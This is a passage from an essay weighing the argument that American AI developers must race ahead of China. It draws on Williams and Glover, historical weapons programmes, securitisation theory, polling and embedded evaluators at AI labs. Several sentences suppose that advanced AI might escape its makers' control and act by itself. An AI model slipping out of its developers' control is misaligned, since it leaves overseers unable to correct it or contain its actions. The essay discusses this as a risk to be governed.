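Zvi Mowshowitz replies on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and encouraging its competitors to join both. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that improving other companies' practices is worth the extra speed. He also uses Amodei's footnote to argue that a company has less need to lead if it can influence the others from second place.

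Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice to please the company. Anthropic's competitors may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A larger problem is that the evidence for the method comes from Amodei, who benefits if people believe that Anthropic's success makes AI safer.

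The public record suggests that the race to the top works better when copying Anthropic is fairly easy and attractive to staff than when it means losing a large customer. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz says that neither company has delivered all the access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. But when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

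The mechanism is also weaker across borders. A researcher choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can affect both, but few people choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek. Published safety techniques spread between countries more easily, and countries have reason to share them even with an enemy, because nobody benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and it did not have to win the arms race first.

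## Whether a worse rival justifies going first

Someone could accept steps 1 to 5 of the move-first argument and still reject step 6, which also depends on the moral principle that people may, or even must, do something dangerous if someone worse would otherwise do it. Politicians use the same principle to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments, saying the victims will be no worse off because another country would have made the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks it often fails to justify the sales.

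### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the principle its best-known test in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job supports the family but does their small children some harm. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to someone with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

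A utilitarian, who judges an action by how much it adds to everyone's well-being, would tell George to accept. His family would be better off, and the weapons research would go more slowly.

Williams thought this answer was wrong. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George accepts that idea, his choices depend on the plans of whoever would otherwise take the job. George may have built his life around opposing such weapons, and Williams thought it absurd, and an attack on George's integrity, to ask him to set that aside because another man's zeal meant that taking the job would lead to a better outcome.

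Williams thought it could sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to spare nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. The villagers are standing in front of Jim, certain to die if he refuses, and they are begging him to accept.

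People who want American companies to move first tend to describe a situation like Jim's, in which only a grim choice can reduce a coming disaster. The threat from China is much less certain than the firing squad in Jim's case, and most of the people at risk from AI have not asked anyone to build it. But far more than twenty lives could be at stake, which makes it harder to put a developer's integrity first. Engineers can build their lives around a conviction, as George might, but a company does not do so.

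George's case also differs from the developer's in a way that weakens the move-first argument. The older chemist wants George in the laboratory because George would work with less enthusiasm than the other candidate, but under step 6, American companies should work as fast as they can. George is more like an engineer who joins an AI company to make it more careful.

### Whether it makes no difference

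Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, was more willing than Williams to accept the older chemist's reasoning. But he knew it might also permit the work of a hired killer or a police torturer, who could truthfully say that someone else would take the job.

Glover did not think that asking "What if everyone did that?" refuted the argument. A full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else will do it, and asking the question then leads to the same answer as asking about one person's choice. A country in a nuclear standoff that ignored what others would do might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed because no other country did.

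Glover looked instead for side effects that people forget. A scientist who turns down weapons work may find something more useful to do. His refusal on principle also makes the field slightly less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his colleagues for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also reinforce themselves in what Glover called spirals, as when a small party's poor result persuades more voters to desert it.

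Glover thought these effects might be too small to matter for an obscure chemist with a family to feed, who should then accept the argument. It would be different for someone as prominent as the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A leading AI company is more like Russell than the chemist. When it enters the field, it draws in money and researchers and gives competitors something to copy or beat. It can also spread good practices, as Anthropic claims to do, so its good and bad side effects may both be large. Either way, the company cannot truthfully say that its choice makes no difference.

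A company might say instead that its latest model adds only slightly to dangers that others have already created. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager this time, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Companies that each add a little danger are in the same position.

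If five laboratories are ready to build the same dangerous system, each can say that its refusal would change nothing because the others would go ahead, although the five together could prevent it. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, calls this the problem of pre-emption and defends a "collectivist" form of utilitarianism in response. On such a view, a company should first ask what all the developers ought to do together. The claim that somebody else will build the system is a poor defence for a company whose own plans give others a reason to build it.

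### Excuses and lesser evils

The other candidate's zeal might justify George in taking the job, meaning that it would be the right thing to do, whereas George's poverty might only excuse him, so that people should blame him less even if he does wrong. *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, an article on the website Butterflies and Wheels, makes the same distinction about people who had to commit atrocities or face punishment or death. We should judge them less harshly because of their predicament, but it does not make what they did right.

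AI companies offer both excuses and justifications for continuing. A company that cannot slow down because its investors would leave has at best an excuse, and nobody else has any reason to want it to continue. A company claims a justification when it says that a more dangerous system will exist if it stops.

Even a sound justification may show only that building the system is the lesser evil. Jim might be right to shoot one villager, but he would still have killed an innocent person. Someone who does a lesser evil should do no more harm than necessary, look for a way to avoid it, and stop once the greater evil is no longer a threat. A company that builds dangerous AI only because of a worse rival should therefore welcome any reliable agreement under which both would stop. It also cannot use the rival to justify risks it takes merely to win customers from another American company.

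### An example with numbers

Whether building is the lesser evil depends on several probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.20, and a more careful developer's AI with probability 0.10. If the careful developer abstains, there is a 0.6 probability that the rival builds and a 0.4 probability that nobody does. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

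If the careful developer builds, it finishes first with probability 0.7 and the rival does with probability 0.3. The risk is (0.7 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.20), or 0.13. If the careful developer abstains, there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody builds the AI, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12. Building is therefore slightly more dangerous, even though the careful developer is twice as safe as the rival.

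| Chance that the rival builds if the careful developer abstains | Risk if it abstains | Risk if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

If the rival is 90 per cent likely to build anyway, the careful developer clearly reduces the risk by building. If that likelihood is 60 per cent, the careful developer could still justify building if its own risk were below about 0.086, which would make it more than 2.3 times as safe as the rival. Much of the disagreement about China is about which row of this table is closest to the truth.

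These figures assume that neither developer becomes less careful when the other enters, which the race models give reason to doubt. If haste raises the rival's risk to 0.30 and the careful developer's to 0.15, building carries a risk of 0.195, so abstaining is safer even in the last row.

The example also includes only the risk from the first system. If the rival still builds its own, and either system could independently cause a catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28, compared with 0.20 from the rival alone. Going first helps only if it stops the rival or makes the rival's system safer. The moral case for step 6 therefore depends on step 4, the claim that the first builder gains a lasting advantage.

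Outcomes other than catastrophe also matter. In the first row, the rival ends up with working AI 48 per cent of the time if the careful developer abstains, and 24 per cent if it builds. Building adds only one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, so an American who dreads Chinese domination could reasonably accept that added risk.

Building may not be better for someone in São Paulo. If the winner always dominates everyone else, building raises the chance of domination by somebody from 48 to 87 per cent, because the United States, the careful developer's country, wins 63 per cent of the time. Leaving catastrophe aside, building is better for this person only if American domination would be less than about 38 per cent as bad as Chinese domination. Many people would say it is, but the answer depends on how the American government would treat foreigners once nobody could stop it, and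 the developer cannot promise anything about that.

The sums also leave out the chance of war and lesser harms such as hacking, surveillance and lost jobs. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk war if it believed it could keep the fighting limited. The example also omits the benefits lost by abstaining, such as new medicines that useful AI might bring years earlier.

### The fear of a German bomb

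The Manhattan Project is the most famous case of scientists building a terrible weapon because a worse government might build it first. Their fear was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In 1942 Germany gave up on a wartime bomb. The Allied scientists didn't know this, so their mistake doesn't mean they reasoned badly, but it shows that a sincere and well-informed estimate of a rival can be badly wrong.

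It is more troubling that the Manhattan Project continued after the evidence changed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Rotblat later said that in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He left that December, when it was clear that there was no German bomb.

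Rotblat wrote in 1985 that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Ending the war might have justified staying, but it was not the reason they had come to Los Alamos. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no realistic prospect of building its own.

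Mateusz adds that the project and the bombings caused the Soviet Union to develop a nuclear arsenal. This is a little too simple, since a small Soviet programme had begun during the war. But Stalin made it a priority after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design that spies had supplied. Rotblat went on to help found Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. By the Cold War each side could point to a real rival, and a Pugwash background paper (2000) describes how thousands of scientists on both sides spent those years inventing improvements to their countries' weapons.

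Like the Manhattan Project, AI development has momentum, and each side knows little about the other's plans. A company may find it even harder to stop than the physicists did, because its investors and customers expect it to continue. The differences mostly weaken the case for moving first. The United States was at war with Germany but is not at war with China, and AI might escape its makers' control and act by itself, which a nuclear bomb cannot do. But AI also has far more peaceful uses than a bomb, so a developer gives up more by abstaining.

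### Renouncing biological weapons

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The secret Soviet programme nevertheless grew until it employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia did not admit that it had existed until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed, despite Nixon's decision, that the Americans were still making such weapons in secret.

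In this case a worse rival did go ahead, yet the American decision to stop still looks right. Continuing would not have stopped the Soviet programme, and it would have added a second set of laboratories from which a disease could escape, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. Nixon's advisers also doubted that germs were much use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Knowing that a rival will build something is therefore not enough to justify building it too.

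A supporter of moving first could fairly say that Nixon gave up a weapon the country hardly needed. Perhaps nothing in the American arsenal would deter a country with superintelligence, so being deceived about AI could do far more harm. The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about twenty years without having to admit it, partly because much of the equipment for making biological weapons also makes vaccines. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be much easier to distinguish from civilian work than a biological weapons programme. That is doubtful while companies use the same kinds of data centre to train their strongest models and to serve ordinary customers, although a large data centre is harder to hide than a fermentation tank.

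### Judging oneself the safer developer

In the numerical example, everyone knows which developer is more careful, but in reality each developer judges its own case. People are bad at judging themselves even when little depends on it. In a 1981 study by the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson, 88 per cent of a group of American students considered themselves safer than the typical driver in the group.

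Having a stake in the answer changes how people interpret evidence. In an experiment published in 1995, the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side first had read the file as a plaintiff or a defendant would, so they could disagree without anyone lying.

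The AI industry's history follows this pattern. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 several former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, founded xAI. The worse rival in these cases was American, and each attempt at a safer alternative added another competitor. Some of the founders may have been right about their rivals, but their companies cannot all have been the safest. xAI scored below two Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index.

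The mistake matters because the argument for building depends on a real difference in safety. Suppose two developers each believe that their own AI carries a risk of 0.10 and the other's 0.20, when both really carry 0.15. Each also thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to build, so each concludes that it should build. But the actual risk is 0.15 if a developer builds and 0.135 (0.9 × 0.15) if it abstains. When two developers are equally safe, neither can reduce the danger by building, because doing so only makes it certain that somebody builds.

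The risk of an honest mistake also grows when several developers decide separately. If each of five has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The developer that acts is likely to be the one that has most overestimated the benefits, so a developer that is more confident than its equally well-informed peers has reason to doubt its judgement.

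### What a developer would need to know

Williams noticed that negative responsibility depends heavily on what a person knows, and he set aside the question of how hard someone must look for better options before acting. An AI company cannot set that question aside, because it has far more time and money to look for them than Jim did in the village square.

A company that justifies going first by pointing to a worse rival would need evidence that the rival will probably build the same kind of system soon, even if the company holds back. Chip purchases, training runs and government orders are better evidence of this than the rival's boasts to investors, which are weak evidence. The company would also have to estimate how much its own progress makes the rival more likely to build, because it would be responsible for that part of the danger.

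Evidence of the company's own safety should come from people who do not profit from the answer. It should cover the system the company plans to build and how fast it plans to build it. A good record with weaker models, developed more slowly, provides little evidence about either. The company also needs a reason to think that finishing first would stop or restrain the second developer. Continued American work on biological weapons, for example, would not have done so. And the company should have seriously tried the alternatives, including offering to stop if the rival does.

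Finally, the company should write down in advance what evidence would make it stop, and give someone outside the project the job of looking for it. The scientists at Los Alamos had no such rule, so when the German threat disappeared, each had to decide alone whether the original reason for the bomb still held, and nearly all stayed.

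## How the national-security argument is used in politics

AI companies and their allies in government often cite the danger from China to persuade legislators, judges and voters. Each appeal supports a particular request, such as permission to build a data centre, and that request may have little to do with who reaches AGI first.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something the audience values. The audience will then tolerate measures it would reject in normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or war. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called this process securitisation.

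Under the theory, a government can securitise an issue successfully whether or not the threat is real. In May 1940, when Britain faced a real threat of German invasion, Parliament took a single day to give the government power over everyone's labour and property. In October 2002, Congress authorised war with Iraq after the Bush administration had warned of weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist.

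*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to AGI, calls the speaker's claim a "securitizing move." The move succeeds only if a relevant audience, such as the public or the legislature, accepts the threat as real and tolerates the exceptional response. According to the paper, the move succeeds more easily when people have no direct experience that contradicts an abstract warning.

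In the move-first argument, the speaker is usually a company head or an official, the threat is a Chinese lead in AI, and the thing that must survive is the United States or democracy. The audience may be Congress, a court or a county council. As the exceptional measure, the speaker often wants the government to do less: pass no new law, override the states' laws, or let the companies regulate themselves. In most examples of securitisation, by contrast, a government asks for more power.

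In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tended to occur close together in official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, and with "stability" in the Chinese texts. They conclude that officials in each place respond to the same alarm about AI with the kind of policy they already practise. American officials manage risks in a market, while Chinese officials protect social order. The same fear of losing to a rival could therefore lead to lighter rules in Washington and tighter political control in Beijing. But word associations are only indirect evidence of what officials intend, and the American texts include a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

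People who want to slow AI down use the same method. When they warn that AI could kill everyone, they too are naming an existential threat and asking for exceptional measures, such as a ban. So calling the national-security framing securitisation is not, by itself, an objection to it.

### What the speakers wanted

American technology companies were citing competition with China before the current contest over AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the leading AI developers cited competition with China in support of several different requests. Google wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying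 AI quickly and to secure more energy for it, warning that American developers might otherwise have to move overseas.

OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Like Google, it complained about state laws, but it also cited competition with China to argue that the government should protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted works without permission, under the American doctrine of fair use. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The company was asking for help with an existing lawsuit, which The New York Times had filed over such training in December 2023.

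Copyright could affect the race, because models need a great deal of text and Chinese developers would not obey an American court. But American companies could also pay copyright holders, and a large bill evidently need not end a company's progress. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a year later it sold shares at a valuation about a thousand times that amount. This only partly tests OpenAI's claim, because the settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

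The national-security argument against state AI laws has had mixed success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, later told a meeting of lawmakers and business leaders that America would win if the government resisted "the siren song of control". He wanted a single national framework in place of "a patchwork of state regulations". Companies might well find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty, but that benefit doesn't depend on competition with China, and a strict national law would also provide it.

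Johnson raised the threat of China again in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports that Johnson warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate. Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, that the companies "can self-regulate", and that they should slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, because a voluntary slowdown would help China as much as a mandatory one. His real objection seems to be to compulsion, though he did support independent auditors and transparency.

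Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has used the threat of China getting ahead for several purposes. In June he called it America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was answering people who object to data centres near their homes.

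A week later Bessent turned the argument against the leading AI companies. He told a House committee that letting the large laboratories capture their regulators would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. At the same hearing he called for more American open-source models to compete with China's (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). This advice is in some tension with his accusation that Chinese companies steal from American models through distillation, since they could simply download an open one.

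Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He had warned in late August that the public backlash against data centres risked giving China the upper hand.

Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, has used that argument to defend his planned 9-gigawatt data centre in Box Elder County, Utah. It would need about as much power as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes his reply to the residents who oppose it. He said on CNN that anyone who wanted China to take over American democracy and free speech should "just stop building data centers".

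The United States has such a large advantage in computing power that no single data centre will decide who leads. But if every county refused, the small losses would add up, as in Glover's example of the bandits. O'Leary's argument therefore supports building enough data centres somewhere in the country, but not necessarily this one in Box Elder County. His audience is also hard to persuade, because people can judge a data centre's noise and its effect on their electricity bills for themselves. Gallup found in spring 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area.

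Alex Karp of Palantir applies the argument to civil liberties. He concedes that surveillance carries "huge dangers" but says Americans will have "far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". That is a good reason to accept more surveillance only if Palantir's products help America keep its lead, and if losing that lead threatens Americans' rights more than their own government does.

### Mutually assured deregulation

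Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind many of these appeals. On this view, each month gained does more for national security than oversight could by removing risks, so a country should win first and regulate later. The title of his paper, "Mutually Assured Deregulation," alludes to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. That gave both sides a reason to hold back, but Abiri thinks mutual deregulation leaves both exposed and still racing.

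He describes a process in which each government expects the other to put speed first. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. Xi Jinping had been telling officials since 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies. Abiri notes that in 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic accuracy requirement from their draft rules on generative AI. Each country can cite the other's ambition as a reason to relax its own rules.

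The same fear weakens international agreements, because neither government wants a limit that might restrict it more than its rival. At the first AI safety summit in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Abiri points out that its only firm commitment was to meet again.

This account is less convincing about China. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence there is more circumstantial, since Beijing deliberates in private. Chinese regulators also kept their political tests and have since added more rules for companies, which a government that cared only about speed would not have done. His description fits catastrophic risk better, because neither national government has binding rules on how developers handle it.

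Abiri then argues that sacrificing rules for a lead in AI would fail even as a security policy, partly because it assumes the lead would last. In a popular public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates a lead of seven months, but even that would be a short advantage to gain by giving up rules that might take years to restore.

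The sacrifice also makes sense only if regulation slows companies enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can save time by telling companies in advance what they must do. After a 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews, the median review of a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A ten-month review would still last longer than the whole American lead, so China is a better example for anyone who thinks that lead is vital. Baidu waited about six months for the regulator to assess its Ernie chatbot, but most leading models got through in weeks once the paperwork was standard. Abiri also admits that bad rules can be expensive. The banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

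Finally, the sacrifice assumes that a country gains more security by being first than it loses by rushing. Abiri considers dangers on three timescales. AI already makes propaganda and hacking cheaper, and the usual remedies for propaganda are regulations, such as labels showing where an image came from and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Within a few years, models may help small groups make biological weapons, which governments could make harder by screening DNA orders and testing models for dangerous abilities. Later, countries racing to AGI might deploy systems they cannot control.

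This is the best part of Abiri's case, because many of the rules at stake protect the country that adopts them. If the United States abandoned DNA screening, it would gain no protection from China and would be easier for terrorists to attack. But the point is strongest for rules that, like DNA screening, hardly slow AI developers down. Even with Abiri's argument, it would be hard to decide whether to stop companies from training more powerful models for a year, because such a law could prevent greater dangers but would also shrink the American lead more.

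### Accusations of bad faith

Other critics doubt that the people who cite the threat from China believe what they say. Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, calls the argument "a self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. He points out that the loudest advocates of faster AI development have money in AI, and that the administration warning about China also let Nvidia resume selling AI chips there. He says officials would not be arming China if they truly feared it.

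The chip sales are good evidence that the administration does not always put the threat first. They are weaker evidence of a con, because supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Officials also disagree among themselves, and Bessent has told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries is "very important". Hyams has a stake in the dispute too, as a board member of a political fundraising group that supports AI guardrails.

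Common Dreams goes further and dismisses the China threat as "nothing more than a performative manipulation" to sell an unpopular technology. That claim is too strong, given the evidence of Chinese hacking and of what the party-state did in Xinjiang. The article is more persuasive about the harm the rhetoric does. It says the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, discouraged academic exchanges and disrupted people's lives. American laboratories rely heavily on researchers of Chinese origin, so driving them away would also weaken the American lead.

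Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, gives a more careful account of the commercial interest. She notes that the laboratories have gone from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China. She suggests that they want to avoid unwelcome rules, gain an advantage over domestic competitors or profit from international tension. She also thinks competition with China is almost the only cause on which both American parties would spend large sums.

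Even so, she thought Amodei and Sam Altman sincerely feared that an adversary would dominate AI, and she agreed that the technology was too powerful to let a rival lead. She worried most that China's leaders would also believe the warnings and respond by racing or trying to stop the Americans.

Defenders of the national-security framing can accept much of this and still argue that the threat is real, even if companies have a motive to exaggerate it. Fear of China has also produced some safeguards. The export controls that began in October 2022 slow a rival without removing any rule at home. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. More recently, Yeni Şafak reports, federal agencies have spent months examining AI models, and Bessent has described a clearing house through which they share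 what they learn about cybersecurity.

The national-security framing can also support opposite policies. Biden's order used a national-security law to require safety reports, and his successor cancelled the requirement in the name of American leadership.

### Checking a useful claim

In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The claim helped the Air Force seek funding and helped John F. Kennedy campaign for president. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States had. The gap did not exist, but it would also have been wrong to dismiss the danger entirely, because the Soviet Union had built a huge missile force by the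 end of the decade.

The lesson for AI is to check a claimed threat against evidence that does not come from the person claiming it. Even if the threat is real, the proposal may do little about it. Export controls reduce China's computing power fairly directly, but overriding a state law on children's chatbots would hardly affect the American lead in AI.

Speakers' sincerity can also be judged by whether they act on their argument when doing so costs them money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, which it said cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This suggests that its fear of China is sincere, although the fear could still be mistaken and some of those companies were its competitors. A company that cites China to resist regulation but will not pay for strong protection against Chinese spies is less credible.

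### China's response to calls for pacing

Beijing is also suspicious of American motives. TechRadar reported on 14 September that Beijing had called the proposed slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", without identifying who used the second phrase. The only Chinese official it quotes is Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. Neither that sentence nor the version of it in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, mentions the Cold War.

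The experts quoted in a Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), were harsher. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a Chinese trade research academy, said the United States assumes others will do to it what it would do to them. A party newspaper chose these comments, so they suggest what Beijing is happy for people to read, but they are not a statement of policy.

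Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, but OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. His suspicion still had some basis, because Amodei's essay called not only for pacing but also for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. A Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to keep China behind. Many Americans are just as doubtful about Chinese statements on safety. A trust dilemma is much harder to escape when each side treats the other's caution as a trick.

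Chinese officials also describe AI as a security threat, but they use the threat to demand more control. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September that AI endangered party rule. This fits Guo and Zhang's account of how the same concern leads to different policies in the two countries.

### What the public thinks

Americans tend to want both a lead over other countries in AI and strict rules for it, but they express little confidence in the companies or the government. The table gives the main results from surveys published in 2025, with the questions paraphrased.

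| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | The same | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or none |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% chose rules, 9% chose speed |
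| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe; 5% said as fast as possible |
| Pew Research Center | Adults in 25 countries, spring 2025 | Do you trust the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively? | Median trust: EU 53%, US 37%, China 27% |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its result supports that cause. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, leans the other way. Eric Schmidt, who has long warned about Chinese competition, founded it to strengthen America's position in technology. Nearly four in five people in the Gallup survey also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But neither option in the question about rules and speed mentioned China, so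 the answers do not show how many people would choose speed if they thought the alternative was a Chinese victory.

All these surveys were done before the incidents of 2026. Common Dreams cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that autumn in which three in four Americans said AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm to society. The article doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size, and people can agree that companies should do more without supporting any particular law.

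Attitudes in China seem very different. In a five-country poll that the public relations firm Edelman published in November 2025, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. That question was about the technology, though, and people in China may be wary of criticising something their government promotes.

Pew's 25-country survey is the most useful for the moral version of the move-first argument because it included countries, such as Kenya and Brazil, that would have to live with whoever wins. However, it asked whom people trust to regulate AI, which is different from whom they trust to build it first. People generally trusted the United States more than China, as step 3 implies, but in the typical country well under half trusted the United States. The European Union was trusted most overall, though few people expect it to win the race.

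## Checks that do not depend on trusting a developer

People who distrust a restaurant can still eat there if a health inspector has the power to inspect the kitchen and to fine the owner or close the place for what she finds. Diners still have to trust the inspector, but she earns nothing from the meals, and a court can review what she does. AI has few inspectors with that independence and power. More outsiders can look inside AI companies now than a year ago, but hardly any of them could make a company stop.

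### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier AI company to check whether it follows its stated practices. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. They would also verify any promise to slow down, which people without inside access cannot do. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

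Under a scheme that began on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories but cannot veto a report, and that METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access and independence, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

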